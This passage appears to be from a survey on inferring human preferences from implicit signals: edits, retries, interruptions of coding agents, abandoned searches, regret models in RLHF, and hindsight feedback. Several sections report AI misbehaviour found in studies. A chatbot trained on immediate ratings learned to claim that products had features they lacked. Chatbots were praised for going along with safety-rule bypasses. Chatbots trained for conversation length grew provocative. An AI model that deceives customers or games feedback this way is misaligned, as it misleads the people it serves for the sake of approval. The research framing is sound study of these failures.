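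The assumption that people react to the latest action therefore looks wrong as a general rule, though they presumably still do so when a car swerves towards a cyclist. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald also concluded that people's decisions depend on what the robot did earlier. In Wang and Fitzgerald's experiment, shuffling the order of the values leading up to an intervention made five of the six models worse at predicting when it would come. But the evidence comes from at most a few hundred hours of people watching robot arms do simple tasks, and Teegavarapu and colleagues say their participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If participants were told to do this, the result partly reflects the instructions.

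When people do wait for progress to stall before intervening, penalizing only the last step blames the wrong movement. Spreading the penalty over earlier steps helps only if it reaches back far enough. At ten steps a second, a discount of 0.9 per step leaves 0.02% of the penalty for a movement eight seconds earlier, while a discount of 0.99 leaves 45%. Treating silence as approval is also a mistake, because the person was hesitating during those eight seconds of circling, perhaps to see whether the robot would recover by itself.

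Jeon and colleagues interpret a stop by comparing whole trajectories, which avoids part of this problem. But they assume the alternative to stopping is the robot's actual plan, which the person usually can't see. Someone who has watched a robot circle for eight seconds probably expects more circling, and may press stop just before the movement that would have put the peg in the hole. The system would then count the stop as evidence against a plan the person would have been happy with.

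## Edits, retries and abandoned sessions with AI assistants

People can stop or correct a chatbot much as they can a robot. They can do the same with a coding agent, which is a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself. They also have easier options, which are to fix a draft themselves, reword the request or close the window. These acts are attractive as training data because they can be collected at no extra cost, and because people who need the result have a reason to get it right. But people are trying to finish their work, not to teach a system, so each act has more than one explanation.

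| What the person does | Comparison a system might infer | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupts a run | Stopping now is better than letting the agent finish | They already have what they need |
| Undoes a change | The old version is better than the new one | They wanted the change, but not yet |
| Edits a draft | The edited text is better than the draft | The facts changed after they asked |
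| Asks for another answer | Some other answer would be better than this one | They liked this one and want more like it |
| Rephrases the request | An answer to the new wording would be better | The old wording left out something important |
| Leaves | Leaving is better than continuing | The last answer settled the matter |

An edit or an undo gives the system both the rejected version and the preferred one, whereas a retry gives it only the rejected one, because nobody has yet written the answer the person would prefer. What looks like a retry may not even be a rejection. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reproduces a chat in which someone asks for 20 themes for a children's summer camp, then for 20 more creative ones, then for "20 more". The paper classifies the last message as a retry without feedback, but the person may have wanted 60 ideas.

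The timing of a suggestion can also affect whether it is accepted as much as its content does. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a two-month trial in which delaying an assistant's code suggestions raised the share that developers accepted from 4.9% to 18.6%. Under a Boltzmann model with β = 1, this increase would imply that the reward of the suggestions rose by 1.5, even if the code was no better.

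### How an edit becomes training data

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, assume that a hidden preference, such as "informal, short, no closing", explains a person's edits. Their method tries to put that preference into words:

1. The person sets a task, such as writing an email from notes. The system finds the most similar earlier tasks and merges the preferences it recorded for them into one description.
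2. It writes a draft that follows the description.
3. The person edits the draft. The system counts the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the draft into the edited version. This count is the cost of the draft.
4. If the cost is above a small threshold, the system asks a language model what preference would explain the edits, and stores the answer. Otherwise it stores the description it has just used.

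The model itself never changes, and the person can read and correct the stored descriptions. In tests with 200 summaries and 200 emails, drafts produced with this method needed less editing than those from the alternatives, but GPT-4 played the user, with a fixed preference for each type of document. When asked to edit a draft directly, GPT-4 always changed something, even if the draft already satisfied the preference, so the researchers had to add a step in which it first decided whether any edit was needed. A human editor with the same habit would lead the system to infer preferences that don't exist.

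The fourth step also treats leaving a draft nearly unchanged as approval. People may keep a draft, like a default pension rate, because they like it or because they never looked at it closely.

Other methods use edits to retrain the model. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. Suppose someone wants a short, informal email with no closing, but the assistant writes a long, formal one with a closing. The person deletes the closing and sends the rest.

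Treating the edited email as a demonstration trains the model to make that text more probable, so it learns to write long, formal emails without a closing. Treating the edit as a comparison trains the model to prefer the edited email to the draft, using a method such as DPO. This is safer because it assumes only that the edited email is better than the draft, not that it is good. The third option is to train a model to predict how much a person will edit a draft, then use reinforcement learning to write drafts with little predicted editing. By this measure the draft looks nearly perfect, because the person deleted only one line. But the amount of editing measures effort rather than importance. Changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" is a tiny edit that could keep someone from missing a meeting, while turning three paragraphs into bullet points is a large edit that may matter very little.

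Misra and colleagues analysed all three mathematically but didn't train a model on cost alone, because it was hard to implement. They tested the other two with simulated users, who were either thorough editors that fixed everything they disliked or partial editors that fixed only some of it. The table shows how much editing a thorough editor then had to do, relative to the length of the response.

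| Training method | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Several models, chosen by cost during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

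Demonstrations from partial editors barely improved the summaries, as the theory predicts. Comparisons worked better with partial editors, but with thorough editors they made summaries worse than no training did. This may be partly because models trained on comparisons tended to repeat themselves. The last method was not the best in any column but was never far behind, so it is a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know how thoroughly people edit. However, no real people took part in the test.

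*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents that developers agreed to share. Of the code the agents wrote, 59% ended up in the saved versions of the projects, and people discarded about 30%. In sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the saved code, 65% of its output survived, but Baumann and colleagues caution that people may have been checking less carefully. Code from these sessions introduced about three times as many security flaws per line as code from sessions where people and agents both contributed. Survival is therefore weak evidence that someone examined the code and approved of it.

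### Looking for dissatisfaction in the next message

Most chat users don't edit the assistant's answer, but their next message often contains a reaction to it. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes a method that extracted more than 170,000 such reactions from chat logs, and reports that training on them was useful. The paper's categories include praising the answer, rephrasing the request, pointing out an error with or without correcting it, and asking for missing information.

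A language model usually sorts users' messages into positive and negative feedback, and its instructions have to specify how to classify unclear ones. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) instructs the model to treat "undo" as a typical negative word and moving on to the next stage as positive, and to lean towards negative if a message sounds neutral. This may work well for a narrow task, but it counts ambiguous messages as complaints.

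In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) checked this kind of sorting by labelling every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Feedback was common, especially later in a conversation, and most of it was negative. But GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

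The feedback also depended on what people had asked. In LMSYS, a collection of chats from a website where people compare chatbots, the prompts that led to complaints were of slightly lower quality than randomly chosen ones, so some of the complaints may reflect a badly worded request. The prompts that led to praise were worse still. Many came from people who were trying to get around a chatbot's safety rules and praised it when it went along with them, so training on this praise would reward the chatbot for giving in. In WildChat, a collection of more everyday conversations, prompts that led to complaints were no worse than average and those that led to praise were the best, so praise can mean different things in the two datasets.

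Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. For most of the tests, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to 20,000 prompts, sometimes after seeing the user's complaint about the original answer. The table shows the results for prompts from WildChat. MT-Bench has short questions, and WildBench has longer, harder ones. Higher scores are better.

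| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, labelled by praise or complaint | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written after seeing the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

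Using the complaints produced the best scores on short questions, but on WildBench it did much worse than using new answers to random prompts, which involved no feedback. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess what people left unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely. With prompts from LMSYS, the complaints helped Vicuna a little on MT-Bench but didn't help Mistral. Much of the improvement in the table comes from imitating a stronger model, which doesn't require knowing who was dissatisfied.

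In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 coding-agent sessions for cases where a developer objected to something the agent had done. It proposed 29,896 cases, but a second check rejected nearly half. In one recurring error, GPT-5.4 reported a problem because it judged the agent's behaviour to be wrong, although the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. Any system that uses one language model to identify complaints about another risks mistaking the first model's judgement for the user's.

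Tang and colleagues attributed 15% of the remaining 16,118 cases to an unclear or incomplete instruction. The share was 44% among cases where the agent had misread what the developer wanted. For example, an agent asked for pagination built a page that kept loading more items as the user scrolled, when the developer wanted numbered pages. The developer's objection in a case like this is good evidence about what they want now, but weaker evidence that the agent should have known.

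The logs also miss cases where people silently reject a change or fix it by hand. Developers are more likely to complain about a broken rule than about a small bug they can repair in seconds. Training data drawn only from these complaints would therefore underrepresent small bugs.

### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people interrupt Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. If every interruption signalled dissatisfaction, people would be getting less satisfied the longer they used the product.

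Experienced users supervise Claude Code differently from new users. By default, it asks for permission before each action. New users let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and people who have used it for 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Suppose a new user and an experienced user each object to its plans in 9 turns out of 100. The new user catches 4 of these when Claude Code asks for permission and interrupts the other 5. The experienced user has turned the requests off and has to interrupt all 9. Their interruption rates are 5% and 9%, although they are equally satisfied.

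A learning system should count refused permissions together with interruptions. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, counts both as pushback, but it lists refused actions as rejections, separately from interruptions, corrections and changes of direction.

Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more human input, or because they have a better sense of when to step in. There is probably also a selection effect, because people who disliked the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions. If so, the group that interrupts most is mostly people who liked the agent enough to keep using it.

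Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions of AI agents. In 32% of them, the person was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% the person had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they were changing the requirements. A system that penalised the agent for every interruption would also penalise it in these last three cases.

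Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This doesn't contradict the finding that more experienced users intervene more often, because that finding counts interventions per turn. It shows that interventions can fall as an agent improves.

In Baumann and colleagues' data, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected after it had finished in another 45.7%. Yet 87.5% of sessions received a success rating of at least 50 out of 100, so frequent objections are compatible with getting the work done. However, the ratings came from a language model, and many of the lowest went to sessions that the user had interrupted and ended before the agent delivered anything useful. Some of those users may have stopped because they had already seen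 enough.

### Leaving without a click

This problem arose in web search long before chatbots. When someone searches and leaves without clicking, the results may have been poor, or the person may have found what they needed on the results page, such as a weather forecast. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, used the term "good abandonment" for cases where the results page meets the person's need without a click or another search.

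Researchers sampled Google searches that the person had not followed with a click or another search within 24 hours. They first judged from the search terms alone whether an ideal results page could meet the need. "1 USD in GBP" passed, while "free ringtones" failed because the person presumably wanted to download something. They then checked whether the actual results page contained the answer. "Taxi fare nyc from la guardia" passed the first step but failed the second because the answer was not on the page.

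Between 19% (on computers in Japan) and 55% (on phones in the United States) of abandoned searches passed or might have passed the first step. The results page clearly or possibly met the need in 56% of these searches on computers and 70% on phones. This is strong evidence against treating every abandoned search as a failure. But the researchers had to guess what each person wanted and couldn't know whether the person had noticed the answer.

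*Leaving So Soon?* (2012) describes another approach, a study that asked people for their reasons at the moment they abandoned a search. Satisfaction was a common reason, but in a fifth of cases the reason was neither satisfaction nor dissatisfaction. A system that sorts departures only into successes and failures will misclassify these cases.

Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, looked for signs of satisfaction in what people did before leaving a search. Sixty people carried out short tasks on a phone, such as finding a sports score, and rated their satisfaction. The total time they spent on the results page did not indicate whether they were satisfied. But satisfied people tended to spend longer on direct answers, relative to the answers' size on the screen, while dissatisfied people swiped more and saw more of the ordinary search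 results.

| Method | Correct on abandoned searches |
|---|---|
| Satisfied only if the person clicked and stayed on the page | 68% |
| Satisfied unless the person searched again | 61% |
| Search terms and other activity in the session | 73% |
| The same, plus swiping and reading | 75% |

The first method classifies every abandoned search as a failure, so its 68% is just the share that failed. The best method improved on this by only 7 percentage points. The second method found nearly all the satisfied people, but more than half of those it classified as satisfied were not. The study may also overstate the value of knowing whether someone searched again. When a person was satisfied with a task, the researchers labelled the last search a success and the earlier ones failures, so they had already assumed that searching again meant dissatisfaction.

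Abandoned chats are harder to interpret because the answer is normally in the chat itself, so a satisfied person may have nothing left to click. Suppose 70% of chats give people what they want, and 90% of those people leave silently. If half of the dissatisfied people also leave silently, while the rest complain or try again, a chat that ends silently has an 81% chance of having succeeded. If 90% of the dissatisfied people leave silently, the chance is 70%, the same as for chats overall. The value of silence as evidence therefore depends on how often dissatisfied people leave silently, which can't be measured from the chat logs.

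Developers could adapt methods from web search to find out whether people who abandoned a session got what they needed. A developer could judge whether a single reply could settle the request, as it could for a unit conversion but probably not for a wedding plan, and then whether the reply did so. Asking a small random sample of people as they leave would show how often those judgements are wrong. Scrolling, copying text, or returning with the same question the next day might also help, although findings from web search suggest that such clues would improve accuracy only modestly.

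Later work on a project provides some evidence of whether a coding agent helped, but it can mislead in the same way as a missing click. In 25% of the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, people wrote all the saved code themselves and used the agent for other things, such as explaining existing code or finding bugs. A system that rewarded only surviving code would count every useful explanation as a failure. Baumann and colleagues also warn that their data may lack sessions that people abandoned. If these made up 10% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73 to 66. At 30%, it would fall to 51. Some of those sessions may have been good abandonments, so scoring them all zero is pessimistic.

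Treating longer conversations as better ones can make a chatbot more provocative. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) describes chatbots trained to favour messages that were followed by a reply or a long conversation. Human judges preferred the answers from one length-based version to the original chatbot's by 12 percentage points. But these versions tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages, and the one trained to get a reply was the most controversial, possibly because provoking people keeps them talking. Training that also favoured messages followed by signs of joy in the user's reply cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

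## Regret

Regret has two meanings in value learning, and either kind can occur without the other. Felt regret is a person's later wish to have chosen otherwise. Regret in reinforcement learning (RL regret) is how far a course of action falls short of the best one available. A lottery winner probably has no felt regret about buying the ticket, but the ticket was a poor bet, so buying it has positive RL regret. Someone who loses a sensible bet may have felt regret even though making the bet had no RL regret.

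Researchers use regret, as defined in reinforcement learning, to model how people judge behaviour, including behaviour that stops halfway. The regret people feel is evidence about their preferences that comes later, once they know how their choice turned out.

### Comparing segments by how far they fall short

When people compare clips of a robot, each clip usually shows a segment, a short stretch of a longer trajectory. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people add up the reward within each segment and compare the totals using the Boltzmann rule. Most later methods use the same summed-reward model.

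Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare RL regret instead. If chance plays no part, the RL regret of a single step is

V*(before) − (reward + V*(after))

where V* is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a situation. In a longer segment, the V* of each situation in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, leaving

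RL regret of a segment = V*(start) − summed reward − V*(end)

The regret model applies the Boltzmann rule to these amounts, so people usually choose the segment with less RL regret.

In Knox and colleagues' main example, every step has a reward of -1 until the agent reaches a goal. In one segment the agent moves two steps away from the goal, and in the other it moves two steps towards it. Suppose both segments start five steps from the goal.

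| Segment | V*(start) | Summed reward | V*(end) | RL regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps away from the goal | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |
| Two steps towards the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

The summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each segment half the time, because both have a total reward of −2. With β at 1, the regret model predicts that people will choose the second segment 98% of the time.

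The difference comes from V*(end), the value of the state in which a segment leaves the person. This term is especially important for partial trajectories, whose reward often falls outside the data. If someone fills a kettle and then stops, the summed-reward model counts the effort but gives no value to the full kettle. The model can also leave out later harm. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The model ranks the first car higher because its segment ends before the impact.

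When chance affects the outcome, the regret model replaces the actual result of each step with the average over all possible results. A ticket that costs 1 and has a one in a thousand chance of paying 100 loses 0.9 on average, so buying it has an RL regret of 0.9 whether it wins or not. Under the summed-reward model, a winning purchase scores 99.

### What the comparisons can reveal

Knox and colleagues call a model of preferences identifiable if unlimited comparisons between segments would always lead to a reward function with the same optimal actions as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. Segments with zero RL regret rank highest and contain only optimal actions, so the ranking shows which actions are optimal in each situation.

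The summed-reward model can fail in three ways:

- People may choose without any noise. Suppose a safe option is worth 0 and a gamble has equal chances of losing 10 or winning a prize. People rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11.
- A task may end sooner or later depending on what the agent does. Adding 2 to the reward of every step doesn't affect comparisons between segments of equal length. But it turns a cost of 1 per step into a gain of 1, and the best plan is then to avoid the goal forever.
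- Each segment may be only one step long. Comparisons then contain no information about how much the person discounts later rewards. Developers of chatbots typically treat a whole answer as a single step.

These proofs assume that people follow the model in question. To find out whether they do, Knox and colleagues taught participants the scoring rules of a delivery game, which gave 50 points for reaching the destination, took away 50 for hitting a sheep and deducted points for most moves. Participants then compared pairs of three-step routes. The researchers removed 93 of the 143 people for failing a comprehension test or preferring to hit a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They also left out the answer "can't tell", so this dataset has no record of indecision either.

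On choices set aside for testing, the regret model gave people's actual answers an average probability of 56%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing (converted from the losses in the paper). The improvement is modest, and both models leave much of people's behaviour unexplained.

A more flexible model, in which Knox and colleagues let the data determine the weight of each part of the formula, reached 58% and gives a better idea of what people were doing. Relative to a weight of 1 for the summed reward, the end of the segment had a weight of 0.94 and the start −0.53. The regret model requires 1 and −1, while the summed-reward model requires zero for both. People therefore cared almost as much about where a segment led as about what happened during it, but they made only about half the allowance for where it began that the regret model requires.

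With enough data, both models learned reward functions that led to near-optimal play, but the regret model did so more often with small datasets. The summed-reward model always did worse than acting at random when trained on the first batch of preferences, so the researchers collected extra comparisons chosen to improve its performance.

### The expected ending

Using V* assumes that the person judging a segment knows the best way to continue from its last moment. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that people are often wrong about this. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of the map reappears on the right, so they prefer moving left as a shortcut. A system that has the true map and uses the regret model will infer that the person values something on the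 left.

Marklund and Van Roy instead score a segment as

summed reward + V(end)

where V is whatever the person believes the ending is worth, right or wrong. The system learns V and the reward function separately. They prove that, under two axioms about how people imagine the future, the reward function is correct even if the beliefs are not. A chess player who likes positions in which they have captured the queen would then have a high V for those positions, while the reward would still come only from winning. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same score, so that choices depend on anticipated as well as realised rewards.

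This formula gives the start of the segment a weight of zero. The weight in Knox and colleagues' data is −0.53, about halfway between zero and the regret model's −1, so it doesn't clearly favour either. They also tried a score that used the best possible ending and ignored the start, and the regret model did at least as well at learning rewards.

People may also expect an agent to continue badly. Suppose a cup of tea has a reward of 5 and the steps left after filling the kettle have a total reward of −2. The full kettle has a V* of 3, but it is worth nothing if the person always wanders off then. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that RL regret should compare the best behaviour with what the agent that produced the segment would go on to do. Using the best continuation assumes that an optimal agent produced every segment. This objection matters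 most for abandoned actions, because a person who gave up is unlikely to continue in the best way.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to half-finished reasoning. A reader may prefer an incomplete solution because they can see where it is going, even though it has produced nothing yet. Kim and colleagues report consistent improvements on tests of mathematics and human preferences. *SP3O* (2026) makes the weaker assumption that people can watch a segment and predict what that particular agent will do next, even if they don't know the best alternative.

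*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the summed-reward model has worked so well in practice, even if people judge segments by RL regret. A system designed to learn rewards from people who judge this way will learn the negative of each step's RL regret. If learned perfectly, this is a good substitute for the reward function, because the best action in every situation scores zero and all others score less. But if errors make the steps of a loop add up to more than zero, an agent can gain by going round it forever.

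Developers can also skip the reward function. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) uses the regret model to train an agent's behaviour directly from comparisons. But even a perfect match to the comparisons leaves some ambiguity because, as *PAWS* (2026) points out, many different values for the individual steps give the same total for a segment. An RL regret of 4 could come from one bad step or from two that were half as bad, so the total doesn't show which steps were bad.

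### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can try to change how people answer to fit the preference model, instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this with the delivery game. They showed people each segment's summed reward or RL regret, taught them to calculate one of these, or changed the question. In place of the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", they asked either which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making".

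| Intervention | People per group | Closer to the summed-reward model? | Closer to the regret model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the amounts | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching, then testing in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching, then testing in a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Slightly, but not statistically significant |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating RL regret and then learning a new game was too tiring. The untrained group's preferences also already matched the regret model fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

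The system usually learned better rewards when people's answers agreed more closely with a model. However, when the researchers taught people to use summed reward and tested them in the same game, the system learned worse reward functions than it did from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the identifiability problems above. In a version of the game with random outcomes, they changed the question to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider how a path had turned out, including luck, but the clearest effect was to move answers towards the regret model, which ignores luck.

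This can reasonably be called measurement. "Which path do you prefer?" could refer to the decision or its result, and a system can interpret the answer better if it knows which one the person had in mind. The researchers aimed to change only how people expressed their preferences. Because they had taught everyone the same scoring rules, they could also check whether the learned rewards led to good play under those rules.

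Outside the laboratory, there are no scoring rules to check against. Someone who has learned a formula will give answers that fit it, whether or not it captures what they care about, so a good fit is no longer evidence that the model is right. A formula could also lead people who have no ranking to produce one. The experiments don't show how often this happens, because the researchers excluded "can't tell" answers here too. Displaying the amounts goes furthest towards shaping preferences, since it uses the reward function that the system is supposed to discover. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept.

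The evidence therefore shows that training can help people communicate a goal someone else gave them. To test whether it also helps them express their own goals, researchers could compare the learned rewards with choices the same people make later, without seeing the formula.

### Feedback after the consequences

People usually rate a chatbot before acting on its advice. The rating therefore depends on how they expect things to turn out, which the chatbot's answer has just influenced. A chatbot trained on such ratings can score well by raising people's hopes.

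Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this incentive by collecting feedback after a simulated outcome. In their main task, the process works like this:

1. A simulated customer asks a shop's chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see their features.
2. The customer decides whether to buy one of them.
3. A language model simulates what happens next. The customer might discover, for example, that a television lacks the 8K resolution they needed.
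4. The customer then judges the chatbot's service.

Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight language model, played the customer and simulated the outcomes. The researchers used 10,000 of its judgements to train smaller chatbots for each of three tasks, covering shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, they also calculated a "true utility" for each customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

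When the customer gave feedback straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the customer gave feedback after the simulated outcome, both measures rose. The simulation can help even if it is imperfect, because it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating.

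Liang and colleagues then tested the shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The researchers used returns to calculate a regret rate.

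| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to think that one chatbot was misleading people. This is strong evidence that asking later can help, but the task was easy for the method. The researchers gave participants fixed requirements, and each disappointment came from information the chatbot already had. People who bought nothing received no new information, so the study couldn't detect felt regret about missing a good product.

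Real conversations show signs of the same problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Some users sent personal messages that the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions received more approval than average. The users who approved may not be the ones who had regrets. Severe cases were rare, and conversation logs contain regret only when someone comes back and mentions it.

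### From "I regret it" to "I preferred otherwise"

A returned television is about the best case for inferring a preference from felt regret, because the buyer wanted the same thing before and after the purchase and would have chosen differently if they had known one more fact. The inference is much weaker when the outcome depends on luck.

Suppose a household pays 100 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing 50,000. If money is all that matters to them, insurance is the better choice because it saves an average of 400 a year, so buying it has an RL regret of zero. But in 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and someone who judges only by the result will wish they had kept the 100. If a Boltzmann system treated each year's preference in hindsight as a choice, 99% of the choices would be against insurance, and the system would infer a gap of 4.6 in favour of going without.

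Asking how much people regret a choice would help. Over 100 typical years, the household loses 9,900 in unnecessary premiums and saves 49,900 in the year of the disaster. A system that averaged these amounts would reach the right conclusion, but only if it observed the one year in a hundred when the insurance paid out.

People may also make choices to avoid feeling regret. In *Regret Theory* (1982), the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed that the value of an outcome depends partly on what the rejected option would have brought. The outcome is worth less to someone if the rejected option would have turned out better, and more if it would have turned out worse. They also assumed that doubling the difference between the two more than doubles its effect.

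| Bet | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If this person takes B instead of A, they will be 1 better off on red and green but 2 worse off on blue. The larger difference matters more to them than the two smaller ones combined, so they choose A. By the same reasoning, they choose B over C and C over A. Their preferences form a cycle, although all three bets offer the same prizes with the same chances. No reward function that gives each bet a single number can represent this. If fitted to equal numbers of each comparison, the Boltzmann model would give the bets equal rewards and predict an even split within each pair, even though this person always has a definite preference.

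Loomes and Sugden argued that such choices are not irrational. A common reply is that a person with circular preferences could pay a little for each swap and end up with the bet they started with. Chris Starmer and Sugden found in 1993 that much of the apparent support for regret theory in earlier experiments came from how the researchers had displayed the bets, because people give an outcome more weight when it is split across two columns. But if the theory is even partly right, a system can't assume that people's choices depend only on the outcomes they receive.

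People can feel regret without wishing they had chosen differently. In *Moral Luck* (1976), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams calls agent-regret, which a bystander will not. He wishes the accident had not happened, but he need not think he should have driven differently. Williams adds that people can regret what they did without wishing, all things considered, that they had acted otherwise, for example when two obligations conflict and they have to break one.

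Some philosophers reply that the driver is making a mistake, or that he suspects he could have been more careful. Susan Wolf argued in *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001) that a driver who felt no worse than a bystander would lack the virtue of being ready to take responsibility for the effects of one's actions. Whichever view is right, a system shouldn't treat this kind of regret as if the person had chosen the other option. Someone who breaks a promise because they need to take a friend to hospital may feel bad about breaking it and still do the same again. Their regret is good evidence that promises matter to them, but not that keeping this one mattered more than helping the friend.

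People often predict badly how much they will regret a choice, so asking them in advance can be unreliable. In *Looking Forward to Looking Backward* (2004), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reported that people expected to feel more regret after narrowly missing a train than passengers who had narrowly missed one actually felt. People seem to underestimate how easily they will avoid blaming themselves. A language model that simulates customers could also overestimate regret, since it learns from what people write about regret, including their predictions.

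### When the choice changes the chooser

The absence of felt regret can mislead too. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman examines a common and seemingly sensible way of making decisions. For example, someone choosing between working on a paper and going to a film decides to work because they realise that tomorrow they will be glad they did.

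Harman then considers parents who are deciding whether their deaf baby should have cochlear implants. If they decide against them, they can expect to be glad later, because they will love the person their child has become, and his deafness will be part of who he is. Harman argues that their later preference would be reasonable but doesn't show that refusing the implants is the right choice now. The gladness would come from an attachment that the decision helped to create.

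One objection to the example is that being disabled is not in itself worse than not being disabled, as Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016). If she is right, the parents' gladness may not need explaining away. In *The View from Here* (2013), R. Jay Wallace accepts that attachments can make regret impossible, and argues that people who affirm someone they love are also committed to affirming the events that made that person's life possible. A mother who had a child much too young may be unable to regret it, but her original decision can still have been unjustified.

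A learning system needs to consider whether the person would have been glad either way. Suppose 90% of people are glad they bought a television that was right for them, and 20% are glad they bought one that was wrong. Gladness favors the purchase having been right by 4.5 to 1, and felt regret favors it having been wrong by 8 to 1. Suppose also that 95% of people are glad they moved to another country if it was the better choice for them, and 90% are glad even if it was the worse one, because by then they have friends and a life there. Gladness favors the move having been right by only 1.06 to 1. Felt regret is rarer than gladness and favors the move having been wrong by 2 to 1. A system that only counted happy movers would conclude that almost everyone should move, and it would reach the same conclusion about staying if it asked the people who stayed.

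## Whether behaviour can reveal why someone hesitated, and how to act when it cannot

Suppose someone with a job offer from abroad opens the acceptance form, hovers over the button for a long time, then clicks it. They may want the job only slightly more than they want to stay, or they may want it very much and be frightened of it.

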